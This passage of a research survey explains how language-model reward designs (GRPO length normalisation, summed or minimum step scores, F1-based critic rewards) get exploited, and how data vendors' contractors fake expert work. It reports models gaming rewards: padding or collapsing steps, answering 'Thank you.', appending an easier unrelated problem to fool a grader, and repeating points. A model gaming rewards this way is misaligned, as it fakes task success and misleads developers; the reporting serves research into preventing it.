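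The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each word carries a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-word answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-word answer, so training discourages long wrong answers much less per word. Among right answers, the division favors short ones, because it reinforces each of their words more strongly.

Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A model that often fails can start giving longer and longer wrong answers even when length isn't rewarded. Many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign that models were learning to think for longer. That may explain some of the growth, since hard problems need more working, but some may come from the division by length.

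The proposed fix divides by a constant instead of by the length of each answer. It needs no extra computing, but a 1,000-word answer now has ten times as much total influence on the update as a 100-word answer with the same advantage.

### Adding up the scores for each step

Checking only the final answer produces one score for a solution that may have dozens of steps. A process reward model scores every step, so it can show where a solution went wrong. Training one takes many labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used collection of human step labels, took 800,000 labels to cover about 12,000 problems.

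The developer must also combine the step scores into one reward, and the method determines how padding affects that reward. In the last two columns of the table, a right step scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Method | Four steps at 0.9 | Padded to twelve steps at 0.9 | Three right, one wrong | Twelve right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 3.6 | 10.8 | 3 | 12 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
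| Take the lowest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Of the ways to combine step rewards, adding them up encourages padding most directly, and it is also the standard method in RL. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Stop Summation* on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Training collapsed by round 25, where each round consists of writing answers and then adjusting the model. By round 80, its average score on five maths tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before RL.

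The model stopped solving the problems, rather than writing endless steps as the table might suggest. In one training example, it wrote three steps of preparation and six of working, with several mistakes in the working. The nine steps scored 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, for a total of 2.54. Stopping after the preparation would have scored 2.71, so training pushed the model to prepare and leave out the working.

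### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest step score. In the example, the solution scores −0.70, and the model can't raise that by adding good steps around the bad one. They only had to transform the step scores, and training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds. On one maths test, the model needed only about 30% as many rounds as a model trained on checked answers to reach the same accuracy.

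Taking the minimum of the step scores removes the gain from padding, but it can also reward writing too little. Suppose the reward model wrongly marks down one sound step in 20. A correct four-step solution would then have no steps wrongly marked down 81% of the time, compared with 54% for a correct twelve-step solution.

Two of the failures Cheng and colleagues saw involved too few steps. In one version, they judged each answer against the average reward per step of the other answers to the same problem. This penalised answers with many steps, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one enormous step. They corrected this by calculating the comparison over tokens and dividing by a fixed maximum length, much like the fix for GRPO.

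The other failure appeared around round 270, when the model began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless greeting a high score even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

They prevented it by supplying the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and rewarding the model for matching them. The model then averaged 53.3% on the five tests, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on checked answers to all the problems. Nearly all of the difference came from one test of 40 problems, and the averages on the other four were about 46% and 45%. Cheng and colleagues reported scores for each method's best saved version, so the scores leave out any later collapse.

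When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five rounds of these answers first appearing. The researchers tried giving them no reward for correctness, but the model then produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

### Averages and step inflation

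Averaging looks safer than adding, because more steps bring no gain if they all score the same. But a solution that contains a mistake earns more if the model splits up its correct steps, because they dilute the mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward of

0.4 × (share of steps marked right) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution),

where the verdict is 1 or 0. A failed solution with three right steps out of four earns 0.30. Splitting the right steps into twelve raises this to 0.37. The gain is small, but GRPO compares answers to the same problem and divides by their spread. When every answer in a group fails, these small differences are all that the model has to learn from.

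The reward and the number of steps rose together during training. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, the model used 19 steps on a problem at round 80 and 39 on the same problem at round 270, spreading simple additions over several steps. Of the four rewards they compared, this one produced the least accurate model.

They used GRPO, which divides by answer length, and this may have contributed to the growth. The division can't fully explain it, because another of their rewards had the opposite effect under the same formula. That reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model learned to pack its entire solution into a single step to earn the full 1/1. A third design applied the verdict only to steps whose own scores agreed with it. This design produced the most accurate model, but in a version with no penalty for extra steps, the number of steps kept growing.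 The reward model followed very long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong.

In the most complete failure, the reward model gave one verdict on the whole response instead of scoring each step. The language model attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model judged the response by that added problem. With the two reward models that checked solutions step by step before giving a verdict, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

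Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring each response to contain exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. A program can easily enforce such format rules, but they only block tricks that someone has already noticed.

The researchers also tried rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of 16 attempts. This worked for about 150 rounds, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority votes among human labellers have a similar weakness.

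With the format rules in place, the best reward model's verdict worked well without any explicit reward for steps. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. The larger computing load came before RL began, when a 32-billion-parameter model checked about 64,000 solutions 16 times each, or roughly a million checks, to produce labels for the reward model.

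### Tying each step to the final answer

Multiplication makes sense if each step's score is the probability that the step is right, given that every earlier step was right. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a reward on this principle. Let h(t) be the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The step earns

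log(1 − h(t)),

and the rewards for all T steps add up to

log[(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))].

A probability can't exceed 1, so each reward is zero or negative, and an extra step can't raise the total. A pointless step leaves the total unchanged if the reward model gives a probability of 1 that the step is harmless, and otherwise lowers it slightly.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from the potential-based method of Ng, Harada and Russell, using the logarithm of the probability of success as the potential. The original guarantee, that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, doesn't fully carry over. For a task that ends, it requires the final potential to be zero, but Zhang and colleagues leave it at its estimated value. When they train without checked answers, there is also no main reward to add the bonus to. The total reward is then the logarithm of the reward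 model's estimated probability that the solution is right, so the method is only as reliable as that estimate.

In their experiments, two rival step rewards climbed quickly during training while the answers became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. The model trained on their own reward avoided this. Trained without checked answers during RL, it averaged 48.5% on six maths tests, compared with 42.2% for the minimum method and 43.7% for a model trained only on checked answers. Its largest gain over the minimum method, from 26.6% to 43.3%, was on a test of 30 problems, so it amounts to five problems.

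The method still depends on knowing which solutions are correct. Its reward model was trained on solutions labelled with whether the final answer was right and where the first mistake occurred. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the first-mistake labels mattered by using reward models to pick the best of 128 answers to each problem in a maths test. Accuracy was 56.6% when the reward model was trained with all the first-mistake labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none.

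A developer can also leave steps unrewarded. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed reward models for reasoning in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and found that step scores are often better than whole-answer scores for choosing among candidate solutions. Their advantage is less clear in RL, where outcome rewards can do better and noisy step scores may lead to severe reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek counted process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Giving up step scores removes the incentive to inflate them, but the developer then needs another way to judge the outcome, and the model may learn more slowly.

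### Critics rewarded for each point they cover

Developers can also reward a model for the number of points it makes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics, reward models that compare two answers, write criticisms and then name the better answer. A critic rewarded only for its final choice can be right half the time by guessing. Even when two strong commercial models chose correctly, they wrote flawed criticisms in 26% and 34% of cases.

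The researchers therefore added a reward for matching criticisms that people had written of the same answers. They first used recall, the share of the human points that the critic also makes. On 49 examples that they had labelled themselves, from critics not trained on recall, one version of it agreed with their judgement 46 times, more often than any alternative they tried. But when they trained the critic on recall, it learned to write an excessive number of criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse while its training reward rose.

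Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match a human one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows how this works when people made three points.

| Critic's output | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, 2 matching | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 points, covering all 3 human ones | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
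| 8 points, covering all 3 human ones | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 6 points, 2 matching | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| The same 6, with each match stated three times | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The critic that makes 20 points scores higher on recall than the one that makes 3, but lower on F1. F1 still leaves some room for padding, because Wang and colleagues gave the bonus whenever F1 exceeded 0.5. A critic that covers all three human points can add five worthless ones and still get the bonus.

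In longer training runs, the critic gamed the F1-based reward by repeating identical criticisms. Its responses became extremely long and its reward for criticism rose, but it chose the better answer less often. Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the reward. Another language model matched the points and may have counted each repetition of a matching point as a new match. In the last row of the table, this would raise precision and lift F1 above the threshold without adding a new point.

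In response, the researchers told the matching model to check first whether the critic had repeated the same argument. This instruction is very easy to add, but a critic might get past it by rewording its points. Any rubric that gives a point for each item an answer covers also measures recall, so it encourages the same padding unless it deducts points for irrelevant or wrong material.

Rewarding criticisms at all takes more data and computation than correcting the formula. It requires human criticisms for part of the data, a matching model, and another model to predict the reward where no human criticism exists. Wang and colleagues report that this lengthened each round of training from 156 to 196 seconds (26%) for a critic with 7 billion parameters, and from 655 to 766 seconds (17%) for one with 32 billion. They limited the increases by running the matching while the critic was still writing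 other responses. Waiting until the critic had finished would have added 85% and 33%.

In return, the smaller critic's average accuracy over seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the higher figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

The new reward may also reduce the older problem of long answers. Wang and colleagues trained another language model for 100 rounds of RL with the smaller critic as its grader. This model wrote shorter answers than one trained with a critic that had been rewarded only for its choices. On average, four other models preferred the shorter answers 52% of the time and the longer ones 39%, with the rest tied. Such judges often favour longer answers, and if these did, their bias would have lowered the score of the model that wrote shorter ones.

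## Contractors and vendors supply data for language models (2023–2026)

The rewards in the previous section depended on material people had made, such as known answers, step labels and written criticisms. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers worked closely with their labellers. AI developers now buy much of their human data through vendors, and a contractor may not know which developer the work is for.

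### Hundreds of vendors and a few big buyers

SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. These buyers have most of the bargaining power. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* mentions a vendor that got 48% of its profits from one technology company, while the buyers use several vendors and compare their offers.

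A vendor that could lose half its profits has as strong a reason to deliver quickly and cheaply as it has to avoid delivering a bad batch. The buyer sees the delivery date and price at once, but faults in the data may take months to appear.

Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, recruits contractors through two platforms it owns, Remotasks and Outlier. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiter of software engineers and moved into data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* puts Mercor's gross revenue at an annual rate of about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, but gives no source.

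Pay varies widely. Outlier offers American doctors up to $180 an hour and Tagalog speakers in the Philippines up to $7.50, according to the Yale researcher Julián Posada, cited in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites an offer of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. AFP (2025) reported that Remotasks paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours.

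Actual earnings depend on how much work is available. DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies platform labour, interviewed 35 Outlier contributors in 12 European countries. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports that they earned an average of €1,214 a month, though some made barely €100 and others more than €4,000.

Outlier has more than 900,000 registered experts and has paid them over $600 million, an average of about $670 each, so most of them have probably done very little work. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that Mindrift, a subsidiary of the data company Toloka, had posted thousands of vacancies with no promise of work. It concluded that such companies use their recruits as collateral to win contracts. If so, the number of registered experts is another count that can rise without a matching increase in value.

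### Prompts, answers and rubrics

A computer can check whether code works by running it, but it has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

The feature follows Katya, a former journalist who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria such an answer should meet. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers called the developer "the client" and did not explain what the data was for.

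A hurried expert could cut corners here in ways a reviewer would struggle to see. For instance, she could base the criteria on her own answer without considering other good answers. The reviewer would find a sound answer that met every criterion, but in training, good answers that took a different approach would lose points under the rubric.

Outlier's tasks have a different weakness. A Spanish mathematician told La Nación that he often writes a prompt on a set topic, gets two answers from a model, rates each one and picks the better. At least one answer must contain an error. This rule screens out prompts that the model already handles well, which have little training value. But a contributor may write several good prompts and be unable to submit any of them because the model answered them all correctly. The contributor can quickly get around the rule by asking an ambiguous question or marking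 a correct answer as wrong. Real errors take longer to find as models improve, so the temptation to fake them grows unless the vendor allows more time.

### Spam in Scale's work for Google

The most detailed account of fabricated work at a vendor concerns Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to have experts in relevant fields train Google's AI systems. Inc. magazine reported on it in June 2025, using leaked internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

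Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning reasoning written by a chatbot instead of an expert. A former manager who reviewed and approved work on Remotasks told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and that there were too few people to track down the spammers. The manager said Scale's allocation team once sent the group 800 spammers, who spammed every task.

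Scale still paid many of the spammers, according to former contractors. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Internal memos and guidelines called for blocking or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such rules also exclude honest workers, and do little to stop anyone with a VPN.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers. The documents and the reply don't necessarily conflict, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and the reply is about what Scale delivered. How much spam reached customers depends on how much the reviewers caught. If 300 of every 1,000 submissions were spam and reviewers removed 90% of it, the customer would get 700 good items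 and 30 bad ones, so about 4% of the delivery would be spam. If overstretched reviewers removed only half, about 18% would be spam. Landymore gives no estimate from either side of how much got through, and nothing in the account shows that spam damaged Google's models.

The account isn't a test of piece rates either, because a contractor on an hourly wage can also submit a chatbot's answer and spend the hour on something else. The former contractors describe a failure to check who was working and what they submitted, which would do harm under either kind of pay.

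A separate leak in 2025 also suggests loose controls, though it doesn't show that the data was poor. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 public Google Docs, some of them editable, with instructions and other project material for Google, Meta and xAI.

### How chatbots made faking cheap

Before chatbots, a contributor faking an expert's answer could type gibberish in seconds, but anyone who read it would reject it. Inventing an answer good enough to pass took nearly as long as writing an honest one. A chatbot produces fluent, relevant and often correct text in seconds.

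In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task. They estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that a substantial share of the workers had used a language model.

An answer pasted from a language model can be good and still be a waste of money. Developers already use models to generate most of their easier demonstrations at very little cost. They pay experts for what their models can't supply, and pasted answers don't provide that.

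A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation is. A task pays $20 and takes an honest contributor an hour, but only three minutes (0.05 hours) with a chatbot. The vendor catches each fake with probability q, pays nothing for it and closes the account. The faker then needs k hours to get a new account. On average, faking earns

20(1 − q) / (0.05 + kq)

dollars an hour, compared with $20 for honest work. The two are equal when q = 0.95/(1 + k).

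| Time needed to replace a closed account | Share of fakes the vendor must catch before honesty pays better |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 hour | 48% |
| 4 hours | 19% |
| 20 hours | 5% |

The vendor needs an almost perfect detector if replacing a banned account takes no time or money, but a mediocre one is enough if it takes half a working week. On these figures, Scale's failure to keep banned contributors out may have mattered more than its difficulty recognising chatbot text. The calculation leaves out people who wouldn't cheat however much they stood to gain, and assumes a faker can always find another task.

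Vendors now check identities more closely. Outlier requires identity documents and a video of the contributor's face, and one worker told La Nación that she had done this seven or eight times in two years. Some people get around such checks by buying verified accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. One member was looking for someone in Spain to set up an account for him. Repeated face checks make a bought account harder to keep, unless the original owner stays available to pass them.

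Fake submissions also overload reviewers. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each task can keep up with ten honest contributors who each finish one task an hour, but it takes two reviewers to keep up with one person who submits 20 fakes an hour.

### The limits of detection

Scale advised supervisors on the Google programme to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool intended to detect ChatGPT's writing. Any such tool will miss some fakes and flag some honest work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are fakes, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest work. It flags 80 fakes and 45 honest submissions, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. An honest contributor who submits 20 tasks has a 64% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

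These mistakes matter because a vendor can penalize the contributors it flags. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms let the company delay or suspend payment during an investigation and close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. A vendor will lose many of its honest contributors if it acts on every flag, though waiting for better evidence means paying for more fakes.

In complaints filed in October 2026, the privacy group noyb alleged that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and that the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, citing Outlier's terms of August 2026, reports that a separate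 tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects.

Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately, and that contributors choose to turn on the screen recorder before they start. Regulators would have to decide whether the tracking is legal.

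Recordings like these can reveal a large block of pasted text, but not a contributor who reads an answer from her phone and types it in. They may also create another measure for contributors to game. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports DiPLab's finding that an automated system assigns Outlier's tasks using data on workers' performance and behaviour. A contributor who believes that a still mouse counts against her has a reason to keep it moving while she thinks.

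The developer can also inspect the data it receives. Scale AI's *Quality Tab*, a documentation page for clients, explains how to audit a random sample of finished tasks and approve, correct or reject each one. If 5% of the tasks in a batch are fake, a sample of 50 will include at least one fake 92% of the time. Gibberish is easy to spot, but chatbot text is harder to recognise and may need a much larger sample. If the auditor recognises only one fake in five, the chance of catching any in a sample of 50 falls to 39%.

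### Twenty minutes a task

Outlier's workers told DiPLab that they usually had about 20 minutes for a task and that the platform halved their pay if they ran over. Bianet interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked for a vendor on a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time for each task, and she got no pay for tasks that ran over.

Time limits like these can pressure contributors to rush, as a piece rate does, even when a vendor advertises an hourly wage. For example, a task that pays $10 and has a 20-minute limit works out to $30 an hour. A contributor who needs 25 minutes to check her work properly earns $24 an hour if only the extra minutes go unpaid, $12 if the platform halves the fee, and nothing if it withholds the fee. Under the two harsher rules, it makes sense to submit unchecked work at 19 minutes. The limit protects the buyer from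 people who stretch out their hours, and it would do little harm if it allowed enough time for careful work.

Workers also hurry because they compete for tasks. Outlier releases work in batches that many people can see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. Waiting is unpaid. A former worker whom Carrer calls Clara finished each task as fast as she could and immediately started another, because otherwise her colleagues would have taken the work. On Victoria's project, the workforce tripled and tasks disappeared within seconds. Her billed time fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

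When tasks are scarce, a worker who is paid by the hour and expects no other task that day earns more by using all the time allowed. Clara's account suggests that workers do better to rush when another task is available to whoever finishes first.

Some of Outlier's incentives explicitly rewarded volume. Thomas Le Bonniec, who led the DiPLab study, told Reuters that workers he interviewed said the platform had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A contributor working all 24 hours would have just over seven minutes per task. At 20 minutes each, 200 tasks would take nearly 67 hours, so the bonus must have applied to much shorter tasks or encouraged very hasty work. The bonus averages 50 cents to $1 per task, but a contributor who has finished 199 tasks would earn all of it by completing one more, however badly.

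### Unclear standards and sudden endings

Workers can't aim for quality if they don't know how the vendor judges it. On Victoria's project, the rubrics kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about the guidelines or faulty tasks. Contributors worried that one poor rating could lose them the job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among US data workers' problems.

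When the score is mostly noise, workers can still get more tasks by working faster, but they get little reliable benefit from taking more care. Fear of dismissal may make them more careful, but it may also lead them to guess what a reviewer likes.

Contractors also have little reason to protect a reputation if the work may end anyway. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until the project ended, and within days the same work reappeared under another name at $16. The journalist Josh Dzieza, who reported her story, interviewed more than 30 workers, according to Infobae. Almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. Hong and colleagues thought the hope of future work had protected quality in several earlier field studies, and workers with experiences like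 these have less of that hope.

Interviews are good evidence that a rule existed, especially when several people describe it independently, but weaker evidence of how common it was. DiPLab's 35 interviewees are a tiny fraction of Outlier's contributors, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk. Some of the organisations publicising the findings also want regulators to act, and one of them, noyb, brought the complaints.

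In a Texas lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor controlled experts' hours, monitored their screens and deducted hours before paying. In California, Scale and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but they deny breaking the law. As of 17 November 2026, the court had given the settlement only preliminary approval.

None of these investigations compared the quality of data made under different time limits or pay. That would take a randomised experiment like the one Heywood and colleagues ran in Shenzhen. A vendor could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning contributors 20 or 40 minutes for the same tasks and having reviewers judge the results without knowing the time limit. The testimony gives good reason to expect hasty work, but it isn't enough to establish how much of that work reached a developer.

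### Errors in test sets made by experts

Outsiders rarely see the data that developers buy, but they can examine published test sets. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems released by Scale AI, were broken. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard problems written by mathematicians.

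Defects like these can distort scores. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, a programmer who solved every task correctly would score only 70%, and a model could score higher only by submitting wrong solutions that the faulty tests accept.

The two figures show that expert authorship doesn't guarantee quality, but they don't show that pay caused the errors. Very hard problems are easy to get wrong and few people can check them, so even a well-paid expert with plenty of time will make mistakes.

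The error rate in private training data could be higher or lower than in published tests. Published tests get more scrutiny, because researchers investigate a task when every strong model fails it, but a developer that trains on a task thousands of times may also notice that its model never passes. A faulty task can waste far more money in computing than it cost to buy, so a developer could justify spending a good deal on checking tasks before training.

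## Contracts meant to pay for quality (2024–2026)

A developer that can't watch its contractors can still choose what it pays them for. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers designed contracts that pay for careful labelling, and others that pay AI companies for the quality of their output instead of its length. This research is mostly theoretical, backed by simulations and a few small experiments. All of these contracts need a check that the party being paid can't easily pass without doing the work.

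### Tasks, hours and mixtures of the two

With pay per task, the buyer knows what each item will cost and can compare vendors' prices. A vendor that finds a quicker way to produce the data saves money and may pass some of the saving on. Mercor concedes these advantages in its guide, although it recommends hourly pay.

One of Mercor's arguments for hourly pay concerns changes to the instructions. Suppose a task takes half an hour and pays $20, or $40 an hour. If the developer then asks for more detailed answers and the task takes 45 minutes, a contractor paid by the task earns about $27 an hour until the vendor negotiates a new price, which Mercor warns can take weeks. A contractor paid by the hour still earns $40 an hour, and the developer pays $30 per task. Task pay therefore puts the cost of a slow task on the worker, who can recover it by hurrying. This is a good reason to pay by the hour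 while a project is still changing, but a weak one for a long run of identical items.

Hourly pay also rewards volume, measured in hours, and contractors can pad their hours by working slowly. Mercor suggests monitoring how long people take and hiring experts who enjoy the work, arguing that they are less likely to cheat for a little extra money. It gives no data on this.

If Mercor's fee were 30% of contractors' pay, it would earn $15 on a one-hour task at $50 an hour, and $22.50 if the same task took 90 minutes. A vendor paid this way earns more when work is slow or wages are high. Mercor admits that such a vendor may recommend overqualified people. Its advice to pay by the hour may still be sound, since OpenAI's researchers also chose hourly pay for their labellers and had no such fee at stake.

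The guide also lists hybrids, each of which corrects one fault and risks another.

| Form of pay | Fault it corrects | Fault it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, plus a bonus per task | Slow work | Rushing |
| Hourly, with a maximum paid time per task | Slow work | Avoiding complex tasks |
| Per task, adjusted for quality | Rushing | Disputes over the quality score |
| Per task, adjusted for difficulty | Choosing easy tasks | Disputes over which tasks are hard |

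Outlier's 20-minute limit resembles the second of these. Adjusting pay for quality addresses the main problem most directly, but the buyer needs a score that contractors will accept and can't easily game.

### A labeller's hidden choice of care

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a labeller who compares pairs of chatbot answers. She chooses the share of comparisons, η, that she considers carefully, and flips a coin for the rest. The buyer can't see η. A single label reveals little about it, because careful people often disagree about which answer is better.

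The buyer could ask an expert to label some of the same comparisons. The chance that the labeller and the expert agree is

(1 + cη)/2,

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½). Here p is the chance that a careful labeller prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 90%, c is 0.64, and agreement rises from 50% for someone who only guesses to 82% for someone who is always careful. If both are 60%, c is 0.04 and agreement rises only from 50% to 52%. Expert checks therefore reveal almost nothing about care when the comparisons are close.

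Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 of each labeller's labels to judge reasonably well how carefully that person worked. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would cover at least 10% to 50% of them, which could remove much of the reason to hire labellers instead of experts.

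They proposed showing the labeller some comparisons twice. The chance that her two answers match is

(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2,

where δ reflects how often a careful person changes her mind. If δ is 0.02, someone who is always careful matches herself 99% of the time, and someone who is careful 80% of the time does so 89% of the time. It doesn't matter whether other people would agree with her. The check needs no expert, though it uses paid time on labels that add little new data. The formula also assumes that someone who was careful the first time is careful the second time.

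### How payment should depend on the checks

In the model, the labeller's satisfaction is G(w) − E(η), where w is her pay and E is the burden of taking care. G flattens as pay rises, so she dislikes risk. The buyer's gain is μ(η) − w, where μ is the value of the data. As a benchmark, Liu, Wang and colleagues took a buyer who can observe η perfectly and pay for exactly the care it wants, η*. They then asked how far a real buyer with n checks falls short. For large n, the shortfall is proportional to

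1/√(I·n·log n) for a base wage plus a fixed bonus for passing, and

1/(I·n) for pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed.

They also proved that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/(I·n). Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under the sliding scale, but only to about 44% under the bonus. These are rates of improvement, so they don't settle which contract is better for a buyer with only 20 checks.

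The quantity I measures how much one check reveals about care, and equals c²/(1 − c²η*²). For repeated labels, 1 − δ replaces c. If η* is 0.9, I is 4.3 for a repeated label with δ at 0.02, 0.61 for an expert check on the clear comparisons above, and 0.0016 for an expert check on the close ones. Under a sliding scale, the buyer would need about seven times as many expert checks as repeated labels on the clear comparisons, and about 2,700 times as many on the close ones.

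The shortfall arises because passing a check depends partly on luck, and a risk-averse labeller wants compensation for that risk. If she were indifferent to risk, a sliding scale could match the benchmark with a single check, but it would need a steep slope of 2E′(η*)/c, where E′ is the burden of a little more care. If E′ is $10, raising η by 0.1 takes about $1 worth of effort. The slope is then about $20 with repeated labels, but $500 with expert checks on close comparisons. She would pass about 52% of those expert checks and earn $259 on average. To bring her average pay down to $10, the buyer would have to charge her $249 to take the job.

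In their simulations, repeated labels generally gave the buyer a better result than expert checks, and the advantage was largest on the dataset with the closest comparisons. The simulated labellers behaved as the model assumes, so the results test the mathematics and not how people would respond.

### Why a bonus brings just enough care

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extended the result for bonuses to many other measures of quality, including scores for written answers. In their simplest case, each check gives a score that varies around the labeller's true quality θ with a standard deviation of 1. She earns a bonus W if her average over n checks reaches a pass mark τ. A little more quality then increases her expected bonus at the rate

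W × √(n/2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2).

The rate is highest at the pass mark and falls quickly on either side, so the labeller has little reason to do much better than the mark. Suppose the bonus is $10 and each unit of quality costs her $5.40 in effort. With 100 checks, if the bonus is worth pursuing, she aims 0.2 above the pass mark and fails 2.3% of the time. With 10,000 checks, she would practically never fail at that margin, so she can cut it to 0.03 and still fail only about once in 600 batches.

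In ordinary statistical testing, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the sample size n grows, because what is being tested doesn't respond to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that when the labeller does respond, a buyer can still get the care it wants, but the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). In some cases, no other pass mark or rejection rule can improve on that rate. They still see an advantage in the bonus, because the buyer knows the labeller will settle close to the pass mark, which gives more direct control than a sliding scale.

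Both models hold the number of labels fixed, so they leave out the pay a careful labeller loses by finishing fewer. Under a piece rate, the buyer would need a larger bonus to make up for that loss.

### Gold questions and chatbots

Liu, Cai and colleagues concluded from their theory that gold questions should have clear answers and should look like the rest of the work, so that labellers can't save their attention for them. They used a reward model to select the comparisons where its predictions were most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, human labels matched the model's prediction for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

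They then tested two such questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone compared nine pairs of answers for safety and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same questions with an instruction to choose a particular response.

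| Accuracy on the other seven questions | Passed both gold questions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

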